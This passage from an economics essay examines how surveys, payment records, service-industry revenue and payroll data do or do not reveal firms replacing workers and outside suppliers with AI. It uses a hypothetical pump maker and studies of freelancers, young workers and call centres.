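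Some of the remaining gap comes from the definition of AI. Goldschlag points out that the researchers asked executives about technologies ranging from language models to robots and self-driving vehicles. For language models alone, the executives' figure is 54 percent, still far above 32 percent.

Survey answers may also depend on who fills in the form. A company might pass a BTOS request to a junior employee who doesn't know what other departments use, although researchers disagree about how common this is. Executives should know more, but Allen suggests they may feel pressure to present AI as evidence of efficiency. Some people use AI without realising it, because it is built into software they already had.

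Employees may also use AI without telling their employer. Allen doubts that this still explains much, given how many executives say their firms use it. The BTOS figures suggest otherwise. If firms that report using AI employ 32 percent of workers, then even if every one of those workers used it, at least another 9 percent of the workforce must use it elsewhere to reach the 41 percent in the worker survey. Counting only people who used it in the previous week, who were 35 percent of workers, the minimum is 3 percent. The true number should be higher, since many employees of AI-using firms don't use AI themselves. (Some of these people probably work for the government or for themselves, and BTOS covers neither.)

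The answer therefore depends on which survey of firms is more accurate. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it. If the pump maker's paralegal had drafted agreements with a free chatbot without telling anyone, the company would have answered no to the BTOS question about AI use.

Worker surveys give different estimates of AI use at work. Goldschlag cites 2025 results from Pew Research and Gallup of 21 and 19 percent, about half the figure in Allen's comparison.

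All these surveys also count light and heavy users alike. A company whose manager occasionally asks a chatbot to shorten an email would count as a user, and so would one that has automated its accounts department. In the Real-Time Population Survey, only 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity.

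### What firms say AI has replaced

The Census Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions to BTOS, most recently between November 2025 and February 2026. The second supplement asked about 15 business functions, including finance, human resources, and legal and compliance work. Among firms that used AI, 52 percent used it for sales and marketing, 45 percent for strategy and business development, and 41 percent for information technology. Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common uses. AI use is therefore most common in the kind of support work that national accounts don't record as output when a firm does it for itself.

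The supplement also asked what AI had replaced. The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) shows how much of the pump maker's case it could have recorded.

| What happened at the pump maker | Question on the form | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts agreements that the paralegal used to draft | Did AI perform a task previously done by an employee? | Yes |
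| Drafting was most of the paralegal's job | How many such tasks were there? | A small number |
| The company didn't replace the paralegal | How did AI affect total employment? | Decreased, or did not change |
| The company stopped using its law firm | None | – |
| It reviews more contracts than before | None | – |

The U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses whether AI had taken over work from employees, and whether it had taken over work from existing software or equipment. It didn't ask about suppliers, so firms had nowhere to report a cancelled contract with a law firm or a call centre. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* also tells businesses not to count contractors as paid employees, so a company that replaced a freelance bookkeeper with AI would probably report no change in employment.

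The answers about employees are hard to turn into amounts of work. A "task" could take five minutes a week or fill someone's whole day. The form asks whether employees' total hours rose or fell, but not how many hours of work AI took over. It doesn't ask about unfilled posts either. If the pump maker had hired a machinist in the month the paralegal left, its total employment would have stayed the same, and whoever filled in the form might reasonably have answered that AI had not changed it.

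Subject to those limits, the results suggest that firms had replaced little work with AI by early 2026. According to Goldschlag, 44 percent of AI-using firms used it to help employees with their tasks, 10 percent used it to take over tasks, and 11 percent used it for new tasks. Of the firms that had AI take over tasks, 71 percent said it took over only a small number. Since 18 percent of firms used AI, roughly 2 percent of American firms had replaced any employee tasks with it.

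Bonney and colleagues report that 66 percent of firms used AI only to help employees. This can be reconciled with the 44 percent if it covers only firms that reported at least one of these effects, which would be about half of all AI users.

Reported effects on employment were smaller still. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the two supplements. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent of firms said AI had increased their total employment and 2.6 percent said AI had reduced it. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Firms that said they didn't use AI skipped this question, so these are percentages of users and possible users. Firms that had cut employment because of AI would be well under 1 percent of all American firms.

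These answers are better evidence about dismissals than about hires that firms never made. A manager knows whether the company let someone go because of AI, but may not know how many people it would have hired without AI. Goldschlag expects the question to become harder to answer, because firms that adopt AI also reorganise and invest, and eventually nobody can say which change affected employment.

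Bonney and colleagues also found, in a statistical comparison, that firms that used AI in more business functions or had invested more in adapting to it tended to have falling employment. Use of AI by individual workers made no difference once the comparison accounted for these factors. AI may have reduced employment where firms built it into their operations, or firms already cutting costs may have been keener to adopt it.

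The supplement is nearly a year old. Since it began, the share of firms using AI has risen by about 7 percentage points, and AI models have become much more capable. The regular BTOS questions can't show whether firms now use AI to replace more work, because they cover only whether a business uses AI and whether it expects to.

### Surveys that ask about time and money

Some worker surveys ask how much time AI saves. Goldschlag reports that in a late 2024 survey of American workers, generative AI saved time equal to 1.4 percent of all working hours. *This Dark Output Problem Is Distorting AI Economics* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a Korean survey in which AI reduced working time by 3.8 percent. The Korean researchers found almost no correlation between time saved and changes in output, and concluded that workers often spent the saved time on leisure at work. If so, employers might not know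 about the savings, and time saved would be a poor estimate of labour replaced.

Official surveys in other countries vary in how much they ask. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers what percentage of staff use AI, how often firms use it, what they spend on it, how it affects their operating costs, and how they expect their workforce to change by 2030. These topics come closer to measuring in-house AI substitution than the core BTOS questions do. But a fall in operating costs could still come from a smaller payroll, a cancelled contract or cheaper electricity.

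*Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that planned AI use had more than doubled since 2024 in the final round of Statistics Canada's business conditions survey, though 52.7 percent of businesses still had no plans to use it. These figures measure intentions, so they aren't comparable with the American rate. For the European Union, The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* cites a European Commission briefing from October 2026, in which roughly three in ten workers and three in ten enterprises used AI. The two shares don't show whether the workers who use AI are at the enterprises that have adopted it.

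### Finding the AI bill

Firms also report their expenses to statistical offices once a year, but the categories are too broad to show a company spending more on AI and less on lawyers. The Census Bureau's expense surveys have traditionally had separate lines for software, data processing and other computer services, and professional and technical services, none of which shows AI spending separately.

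The pump maker's AI costs could fall under several cost categories. Its bookkeeper might record the monthly subscription as software or as a computer service. A consultant's fee for setting up the model would be a professional service. A server would be capital expenditure, which firms report separately from running costs. If the company got AI as part of an office software package, the bookkeeper might not know how much of the price was for AI.

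Savings are just as hard to find. Suppose the pump maker spent $50,000 on its law firm and $150,000 on engineering consultants last year. This year it replaces the law firm with AI and spends the $50,000 on extra engineering advice. It reports $200,000 in professional services spending in both years. Adding up the reports of every pump maker wouldn't help, because the totals would still combine legal and engineering spending.

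One of these gaps may soon close. The Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older Census Bureau surveys in 2023, was due to include a question about AI expenses in its 2025 round. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) had called for basic coverage of AI investment. Researchers could use the answers to check whether firms that spend more on AI spend less on staff or professional services. They would still have to infer what the AI had replaced, and a firm that runs a free model on its own computers might report no AI expenses at all.

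The results will also take time. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 the bureau released the survey's second set of results, from about 350,000 companies. Those results describe 2024, so at the same pace the first figures on AI expenses would appear in late 2027. The bureau's Annual Business Survey, which has sometimes asked how AI affects the number of workers, is no faster. Its 2023 round covered AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the results came out in autumn 2024.

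Private payment records are available much sooner than survey results. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported in October that more than half of the businesses in one set of these records were paying for AI by September.

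## Do spending records show firms replacing outside services with AI?

When the pump maker drops its law firm and has AI review the contracts, it brings work back inside the company. For decades, American firms outsourced work to agencies and contractors, and economists found that this shift distorted official figures on jobs and productivity for years.

### When manufacturers moved work out

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 pumps a year with 100 employees, then replaces ten of them with workers from a staffing agency who do the same jobs. Statisticians count agency workers as employees of the agency, so manufacturing appears to have lost ten jobs. Output per manufacturing employee rises by 11 percent, although the factory is no more efficient.

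*Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Employment Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka, 2006) estimates how many staffing agency workers were placed in manufacturing. It combines a large employer survey, which recorded the occupations of agency workers, with a household survey in which temporary workers named the industries they were sent to. About 86 percent of agency production workers worked in manufacturing, but only 19 percent of agency office staff did. The paper uses these shares to estimate that the number of agency workers in manufacturing rose from 419,000 in 1989 to more than 1.4 million in 2000.

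Official manufacturing employment fell by 4.1 percent over those years, but with agency workers included, it rose by 1.4 percent. The shift to agency workers added about half a percentage point a year to recorded growth in output per worker, or 14 percent of the total. In the 2001 recession, manufacturers cut agency staff disproportionately. Because the productivity figures left those workers out, they instead understated growth between 2000 and 2001 by 1.2 points.

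*Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka, 2012) estimated that agency workers added 9.2 percent to manufacturing employment in 2006, up from 2.3 percent in 1989. A later update, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services*, found that official figures still overstated productivity growth, on balance, between 2007 and 2015. In *The Rise of the Contract Workforce in U.S. Manufacturing*, Dey and Houseman (2025) attribute more than 22 percent of the fall in core factory jobs between 1990 and 2018 to the use of contract workers.

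These estimates mostly concern production-line workers. Outsourced legal, accounting and computing work is closer to what AI does now, but harder to trace. Dey and Houseman cite an estimate by the economist Berlingieri that outsourcing to professional and business services explains a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment between 1948 and 2002.

AI could now reverse the distortion. Suppose the factory with 100 employees also buys office services that require the equivalent of five full-time workers at outside firms. It then cancels those contracts and hires one person to do all the work with AI. The labour needed to make and sell the pumps falls from 105 people to 101, but the factory's own workforce grows from 100 to 101. Output per manufacturing employee therefore drops by about 1 percent, even though efficiency has improved.

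### Payments to freelancers and AI companies

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payment records from Ramp, an expense management company, to look for evidence that firms are replacing outside workers with AI. Stevens is Ramp's director of applied sciences. The records cover company card and bill payments by thousands of firms from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. They are better evidence than a survey of what managers plan to cut because they show what firms paid.

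The study compares payments to seven online freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, with payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. It leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta because Ramp couldn't separate spending on their AI products from spending on everything else they sell. It includes only firms that used these marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

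Between the fourth quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66 percent to 0.14 percent, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

These totals don't show that AI caused the fall, so Stevens also compared firms with each other. If firms were replacing freelancers with AI, those that had relied on freelancers most should have changed their spending most. Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, then compared how each group's spending changed after ChatGPT's release. This comparison, which economists call a difference-in-differences design, allows for fixed differences between firms and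 for trends that affected all of them.

By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. The AI companies' share had risen by 0.8 points more. The most exposed firms also began spending on AI earlier. (The paper describes the groups as quartiles, but also says the top group put at least 75 percent of its spending through the marketplaces. That is hard to believe of a quarter of the firms when the overall share was under 1 percent.)

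In the study's best-known result, the most exposed firms spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. In the next group the figure was 30 cents, though this estimate was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

Even the lower figure is imprecise. The paper says it implies savings of 20 to 25 times, which would mean 4 to 5 cents per dollar, and dividing 0.8 by 15 also gives about 5 cents. As Stevens points out, the figure also excludes the cost of running AI systems and of the engineers who maintain them.

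### What else could explain the fall

The way the study selects firms could produce much of the decline by itself. A company that paid a freelancer to redesign its website in the first half of 2022 would be in the sample, and perhaps in the most exposed group. It would probably have spent less on freelancers later, with or without AI. Companies that first hired freelancers in 2023 aren't in the sample, so their spending doesn't offset the decline. Stevens acknowledges that the most exposed firms were already spending significantly less on the marketplaces just before ChatGPT's release than in late 2021. But the later drop was much larger and it lasted, so selection may not explain all of it.

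This also affects the 3-cent figure. If AI caused only 5 of the 15 points, the same increase in AI spending would have replaced a third as much freelance work, and the cost per dollar replaced would be three times as high.

The drop in spending also followed ChatGPT's release less closely than the shares suggest. Total spending on the marketplaces didn't start to shrink until about the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years after the release. Before then, their share fell because the firms' other spending was growing faster.

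Payment records don't show what happened to the work. A firm that stopped paying a freelance marketplace may have hired its favourite freelancer, or started paying that person directly to avoid the marketplace's fee. Some firms in Ramp's records were hiring. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched Ramp's records to workforce data for 21,559 firms and found that employment grew by about 10 percent after adoption at the firms that invested most in AI.

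Most of the AI spending must have been for something other than replacing freelancers. The AI companies' share rose by 2.85 points while the marketplaces' share fell by about half a point. Even if firms had moved every dollar they saved on freelancers to AI, that money would have paid for less than a fifth of the increase.

Ramp's customers aren't typical firms. American businesses bought $11.7 trillion of intermediate inputs in 2007. If they spent 2.85 percent of even that amount on two AI companies, the total would be more than $330 billion a year, about twice what Korinek and McKelvey estimate for all AI services produced in the United States in 2025.

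Evidence from freelance marketplaces makes it more likely that AI reduced demand. *“Generate” the Future of Work through AI* (2023) compared types of freelance work that language models affected more and less, and estimated that generative AI had cut the average monthly value of transactions by 31.5 percent, from about $2,960 to $2,030. Demand dropped soon after ChatGPT's release, while the supply of freelancers fell more slowly and by less, so more of them competed for each job. This study doesn't depend on following firms that happened to be buying in early 2022. Together with the payment records, it is good evidence that AI has replaced some freelance work, but it doesn't strongly support any particular exchange rate.

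It is much less clear that the same is happening to law firms or advertising agencies. *AI's first substitution*, Ramp's own commentary on the study, argues that freelancers are the easiest workers to cut. A firm can let their contracts expire without paying severance, and it usually hires them for a defined task, such as a logo or a blog post, that needs little knowledge of the company. A law firm that has advised a company for ten years is harder to replace. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also warns that the marketplaces are a small part of the labour market and consist mostly of short contracts with individuals, so it is difficult to generalise from them.

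### Have suppliers lost business?

If firms across the economy were replacing many outside services with AI, their suppliers' sales should weaken. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Services Survey collects data on service companies' revenue, and BEA uses the results to estimate GDP, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Services*.

The bureau publishes a series for each industry under its classification code. *Revenue from Businesses for 5411* covers what law firms earn from business customers, and *Total Revenue for 5411* covers what they earn from all customers. *Revenue from Businesses for 5414* covers what design firms earn from business customers. *Total Revenue for 5415* covers computer services, *Total Revenue for 5418* covers advertising, *Total Revenue for 561* covers administrative support, and *Total Revenue for 5613* covers staffing.

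| Service | Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Legal services, business customers | Q1 2026 | $65.6 billion | +6.6% |
| Legal services, all customers | Q1 2026 | $107.3 billion | +13.9% |
| Computer systems design | Q1 2026 | $191.6 billion | +6.2% |
| Advertising and public relations | Q1 2026 | $52.1 billion | +3.2% |
| Specialised design, business customers | Q4 2025 | $7.4 billion | +12.6% |
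| Administrative and support services | Q2 2026 | $313.9 billion | +2.8% |
| Employment services (part of the line above) | Q4 2025 | $110.7 billion | −3.7% |

Only staffing agencies earned less than they had a year earlier. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, so some of the growth in the other industries reflects rising prices. All of them predate a revision the bureau scheduled for November 2026.

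Law firms' revenue is the clearest evidence against a large shift from outside services to AI. Their revenue from businesses grew by about 2.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2019, compared with 1 percent in 2023, 9 percent in 2024 and 11 percent in 2025. Businesses could have bought less legal work in 2025 than in 2024 only if fees rose by more than 11 percent.

However, business customers provided 61 percent of law firms' revenue in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 2003. The share would fall if companies were replacing lawyers with AI faster than households and other clients were. But it has been drifting down from 82 percent for two decades, and over 2025 as a whole, revenue from businesses grew slightly faster than the rest. A few large settlements for individual clients might be enough to explain the low share in a single quarter.

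Smaller changes would not show up in the data. Suppose companies replaced 2 percent of their outside legal work with AI in 2025. Law firms' revenue from businesses grew by 11 percent that year and would have grown by 13 percent without AI. Nobody could have detected that difference, because the growth rate had jumped by 8 points the year before.

A law firm might use AI and charge its usual fee, like the accounting firm in the kettle economy, so steady revenue also doesn't mean that people are still doing the work.

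A fall in spending should be easiest to find in marketing, the most common use of AI in the Census Bureau's 2025–26 survey. Advertising and public relations had the weakest growth of the professional services in the table, and inflation might account for all of it. The figure is also an early estimate. Design is even more puzzling, because logos and graphics are typical freelance work but design firms' revenue from businesses rose by 12.6 percent. This may be partly because the category also includes interior and industrial designers. The revenue figures also cover only businesses with employees, so they leave out most individual freelancers. A company could stop buying $200 logos on Fiverr without affecting any number in the table.

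AI may be creating some work for computer services firms as well as replacing some. Clients might now use AI to write custom software and run their own systems instead of paying these firms to do it, but they also pay these firms to install AI, so the industry's total revenue combines the two effects.

Packaged software comes from a separate industry, and its sales are an even weaker guide to whether firms are replacing outside purchases with AI. Microsoft and Intuit, for example, raised prices as they added AI features, so software publishers could earn more even while some customers cancelled products and had AI write replacements. Cancelling software can also affect GDP differently from dropping a law firm. Suppose a company cancels a $100,000 subscription that is billed monthly, and its programmers build a replacement for $50,000. The old fee was counted as an intermediate input, but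 the new program is counted as investment, so recorded GDP could rise by $50,000 in the year they build it.

Staffing agencies' revenue may have fallen because AI is doing temporary office work. The reasons Ramp gives for firms cutting freelancers first also apply to agency staff. But manufacturers also cut agency workers disproportionately in 2001, long before language models, so the recent fall could equally be due to employers' caution. Office work is also a minority of what agencies supply. Dey and colleagues found that office and administrative staff fell from 42 percent of agency workers in 1989 to 24 percent in 2004, while manual workers rose to 48 percent.

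Administrative and support services as a whole still grew, but the category is too broad to help much because it groups call centres with cleaners, security guards and staffing agencies.

### Finding out who stopped buying

The quarterly survey's results come out fairly quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2026/2027 Release Schedule for the Advance Quarterly Services Report* lists 10 December as the release date for the full third-quarter 2026 results, about ten weeks after the quarter ended. More complete data arrive much later. The November revision was scheduled to add results from the bureau's annual surveys for 2023 and 2024.

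Revenue figures don't show which industries stopped buying. Supply and use tables should, but the history of agency work suggests that they can be slow and badly wrong. When Dey and colleagues wrote in December 2006, BEA produced its most thorough version, the benchmark input-output tables, every five years. The newest described 1997, and those for 2002 were due in 2007. If a manufacturer switched to agency staff in 1998, the change would therefore have taken about nine years to appear.

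When the tables did come out, they showed the wrong trend. The share of staffing agencies' output that BEA assigned to manufacturing fell from about 15 percent in 1992 to 5 percent in 1997, while Dey and colleagues estimated that the share of agency workers in manufacturing rose from 29 to 36 percent. BEA had to infer who used the agencies from what Dey and colleagues call "indirect and very limited evidence".

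The error also affected estimates of total factor productivity. This measure counts purchased services as inputs, so moving staff to an agency shouldn't raise it. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics took its data on manufacturers' purchases from these tables. It estimated that all purchased services together contributed no more to manufacturing productivity during the 1990s than Dey and colleagues found staffing agencies alone had contributed.

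Statisticians could make a similar mistake with AI in the years between detailed surveys, because BEA typically scales its earlier tables to fit newer totals. Suppose law firms sell 100 units of legal services, 10 to pump makers and 90 to all other industries. The pump makers then switch to AI and stop buying legal services, so law firms sell 90. If BEA simply scaled the old table down by 10 percent, the new table would show pump makers still buying 9 units and all other industries buying 81.

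Until more detailed expense data became available, the pump makers would appear to use more inputs than they did, and other industries would appear to use fewer. The statistics would therefore attribute some of the productivity gain from the pump makers' AI to industries that had changed nothing.

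## Does in-house AI use show up in hiring data?

Job statistics mostly record events, such as hires, job advertisements and layoffs. When the pump maker's paralegal left and AI took over the drafting, the only event was one person changing jobs. The company didn't advertise the post, so vacancy surveys had nothing to count, and it laid no one off. Its payroll fell by one, as it does whenever someone leaves. The person it would otherwise have hired lost out on a job but has no way of knowing that.

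Suppose 1,000 companies employ ten paralegals each, and a fifth of the paralegals leave every year. The companies normally hire 2,000 replacements, but this year they give some of the work to AI and hire 1,500. Hiring falls by 25 percent, while the number of paralegals falls by only 5 percent, from 10,000 to 9,500, and no one is dismissed. If most of the replacements would have been recent graduates, the drop in hiring mainly affects young people.

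Hiring would fall just as much if the companies had less legal work. To tell whether AI is the cause, researchers need a comparison group of workers whom AI affects less but whose employment would otherwise have followed the same path. Official US surveys are poorly suited to this. Goldschlag points out that the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate covers about 65,000 households, too few to study groups as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25. The official survey of occupations is more detailed but comes out only once a year, and neither survey includes questions about AI.

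### The gap among young workers

Payroll companies have much larger and more recent records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from one of them, ADP, on the same set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of the work AI could affect.

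Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). By the same calculation, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

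Nearly half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared. Some of that growth may be a result of AI. A graduate who works in a shop because no company is hiring paralegals lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other, so the gap counts that person twice.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment rose 6 percent in the sample as a whole and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

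### Fewer hires or more departures?

The gap in young people's employment between occupations with high and low exposure to AI comes from a divergence in hiring rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young people left their jobs fell after 2022, and that it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The rate should have risen if firms had been dismissing young staff to make way for AI.

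Evidence from other countries is similar. Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs* quotes an Irish government report that found AI had affected the labour market mainly through "changes in hiring and entry". In Canada, CSLS (2026) attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than job losses.

If firms replaced workers with in-house AI mostly by waiting for people to leave, hiring would fall without a rise in layoffs. But hiring has been weak in general. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job advertising site, calculates that in the three months to November 2025, Canadian employers hired at a rate 22 percent below the 2017–2019 average, while the layoff rate was 9 percent below it. When firms neither hire nor fire much, young people suffer most because they are the ones who need to be hired. A fall in hiring therefore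 supports the AI explanation only if it is larger in jobs exposed to AI.

A 2026 study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

### What an exposure score measures

The study's main exposure scores come from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate the tasks in O*NET, a US database that lists what people in each occupation do. A task gets a full point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and half a point if this would require extra software built around the model. An occupation's score is roughly the average across its tasks. If a paralegal had ten tasks, three earning a full point and four earning half a point, the score would be 0.5.

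The score is a judgment about what AI could do. A paralegal at a firm that bans AI gets the same score as one at a firm that has automated most of its drafting. The score also doesn't distinguish between AI that replaces a paralegal and AI that lets the same paralegal handle twice as many contracts. Scores can be even less reliable in other countries. The Bank of Canada, for instance, converts estimates for American occupations to the nearest Canadian equivalents.

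Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried a measure based on use. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes data on which O*NET tasks people's conversations with Claude relate to, and whether Claude does the task or helps the person do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mostly did the task. A difference of one standard deviation on this measure was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Use in which Claude helped people do the task had no significant association with young people's employment, and a small positive association with employment among workers over 40.

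These results are the study's best evidence that AI is replacing some young workers. A general slump in office jobs would not obviously affect jobs differently depending on whether people delegate the tasks to AI or do them with its help. But the data on AI use come from Claude's users, not from the employers in the payroll records. A student who asks Claude to explain a contract adds to the measured use for legal work, although no law firm is involved.

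A rough calculation shows how much the distinction between exposure and use matters. Firms that used AI employed 32 percent of American workers in the winter of 2025–26, according to the Census Bureau's survey. If AI caused the whole 19 percent gap, and only at those firms, they would have to employ about 59 percent fewer young people in exposed jobs than they otherwise would. Executives placed 54 percent of workers at firms using language models, and with that share the required reduction falls to 35 percent. Exposed jobs are probably more common at firms that use AI, which would lower the required reduction further.

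An executive could easily miss even a 35 percent cut, or attribute it to something else. Young people in exposed jobs make up less than 6 percent of the payroll sample, so the cut would reduce a typical firm's staff by about 2 percent. Still, the calculation makes it less likely that AI use explains the whole gap, unless firms without AI have also held back on hiring because they expect to use it soon.

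### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms often hire less when borrowing becomes more expensive. Software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in fields exposed to AI are struggling but call the AI explanation "flawed".

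To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between them. The table shows how much lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was in the most exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
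| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All of these | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not show how software or consulting firms react. But the gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is harder to explain by interest rates.

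Over-hiring by technology companies can't explain the gap either, since leaving out computer occupations barely changes it and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. Exposed jobs also saw a wider boom during the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020. That rise had reversed by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen by about another 17 points. If firms were only correcting for the boom, the decline should have stopped once relative employment returned to its earlier level.

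Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for it cuts the gap by half or more, and the remaining gap is only weakly significant for firms followed since 2018 and not significant for those followed since 2021. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, while graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so the data contain few good comparisons between jobs with similar education but different exposure.

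If AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. If graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower, adjusted estimates are better. Evidence supports both explanations. In occupations where few workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so education can't be the whole explanation. But in occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure made much less difference.

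Remote work may also matter, because it makes junior staff harder to train. It explains little of the gap in the payroll data, but Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that it explained much more of the gap in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

The study also compares exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as losing a big customer. The estimates still point to a decline for young workers, but some are less precise than others, and they changed when the researchers prepared the data differently.

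### Does the gap appear in other data?

ADP's customers in the study are larger than typical American firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points between 2022 and 2024. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, the gap over the same period was only 2.2 points and could not be distinguished from zero.

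The survey and the payroll data show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while the payroll data show it growing 7 points more slowly. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of this difference. Applying the 19 percent figure to the whole economy would be unwise, but there is good evidence of a large gap in the office industries that use AI most.

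In the Federal Reserve working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) see some effect of AI on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but describe its effects on the labour market so far as small and "somewhat mixed".

Canadian data provide evidence against an AI effect on youth hiring. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study that used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. The study compared hiring in the six months before ChatGPT's release with hiring in the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4.0 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent in jobs where AI seemed most likely to replace people. If AI were the main reason for weak youth hiring,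 the rate should have fallen more in the second group.

Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. But it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's authors, suggests firms may have overhired then. Mehdi also mentions American tariffs and large swings in immigration, which make it hard to isolate an effect of AI in Canada.

The Canadian and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the age groups differ. In the American payroll data, the gap was large for people aged 22 to 25 but only about 5 to 7 points for those aged 26 to 30. The Canadian average covers teenagers through 29-year-olds, so it could hide a similar pattern. The Bank of Canada also finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are having increasing trouble finding work. Still, the American gap comes from hiring, which the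 Statistics Canada study measures directly, so the study is evidence against the idea that AI has already changed youth hiring everywhere.

### Call centres

Customer support is one of the jobs AI models do most easily, and many companies buy it from outside firms. If the kettle maker had used a call centre in Manila and replaced it with AI, its own payroll would have stayed the same. The lost jobs would have been in the Philippines, so neither American payroll data nor American layoff notices would have shown them.

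*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, finds that global call centre employment has fallen 5.3 percent since its peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters but in none of the 62 before them, which go back to 2009. Moving call centres from rich countries to poorer ones can't explain the decline, because that would leave the global total roughly unchanged.

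The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, but Revelio's count has no comparison group, so it can't rule out other explanations. Customers might also be calling less because they can do more through apps and websites. The Philippines would be among the first countries to suffer if foreign companies were dropping call centres quickly, but its wider outsourcing industry is still growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the industry's workforce at about 1.9 million in 2025.

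### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

The most direct test of in-house AI substitution is whether a firm hires fewer people after it adopts AI. Researchers can't run this test with the ADP data because the firms are anonymous and can't be matched to information on their AI use. Studies that can match firms to their AI use have reached conflicting results.

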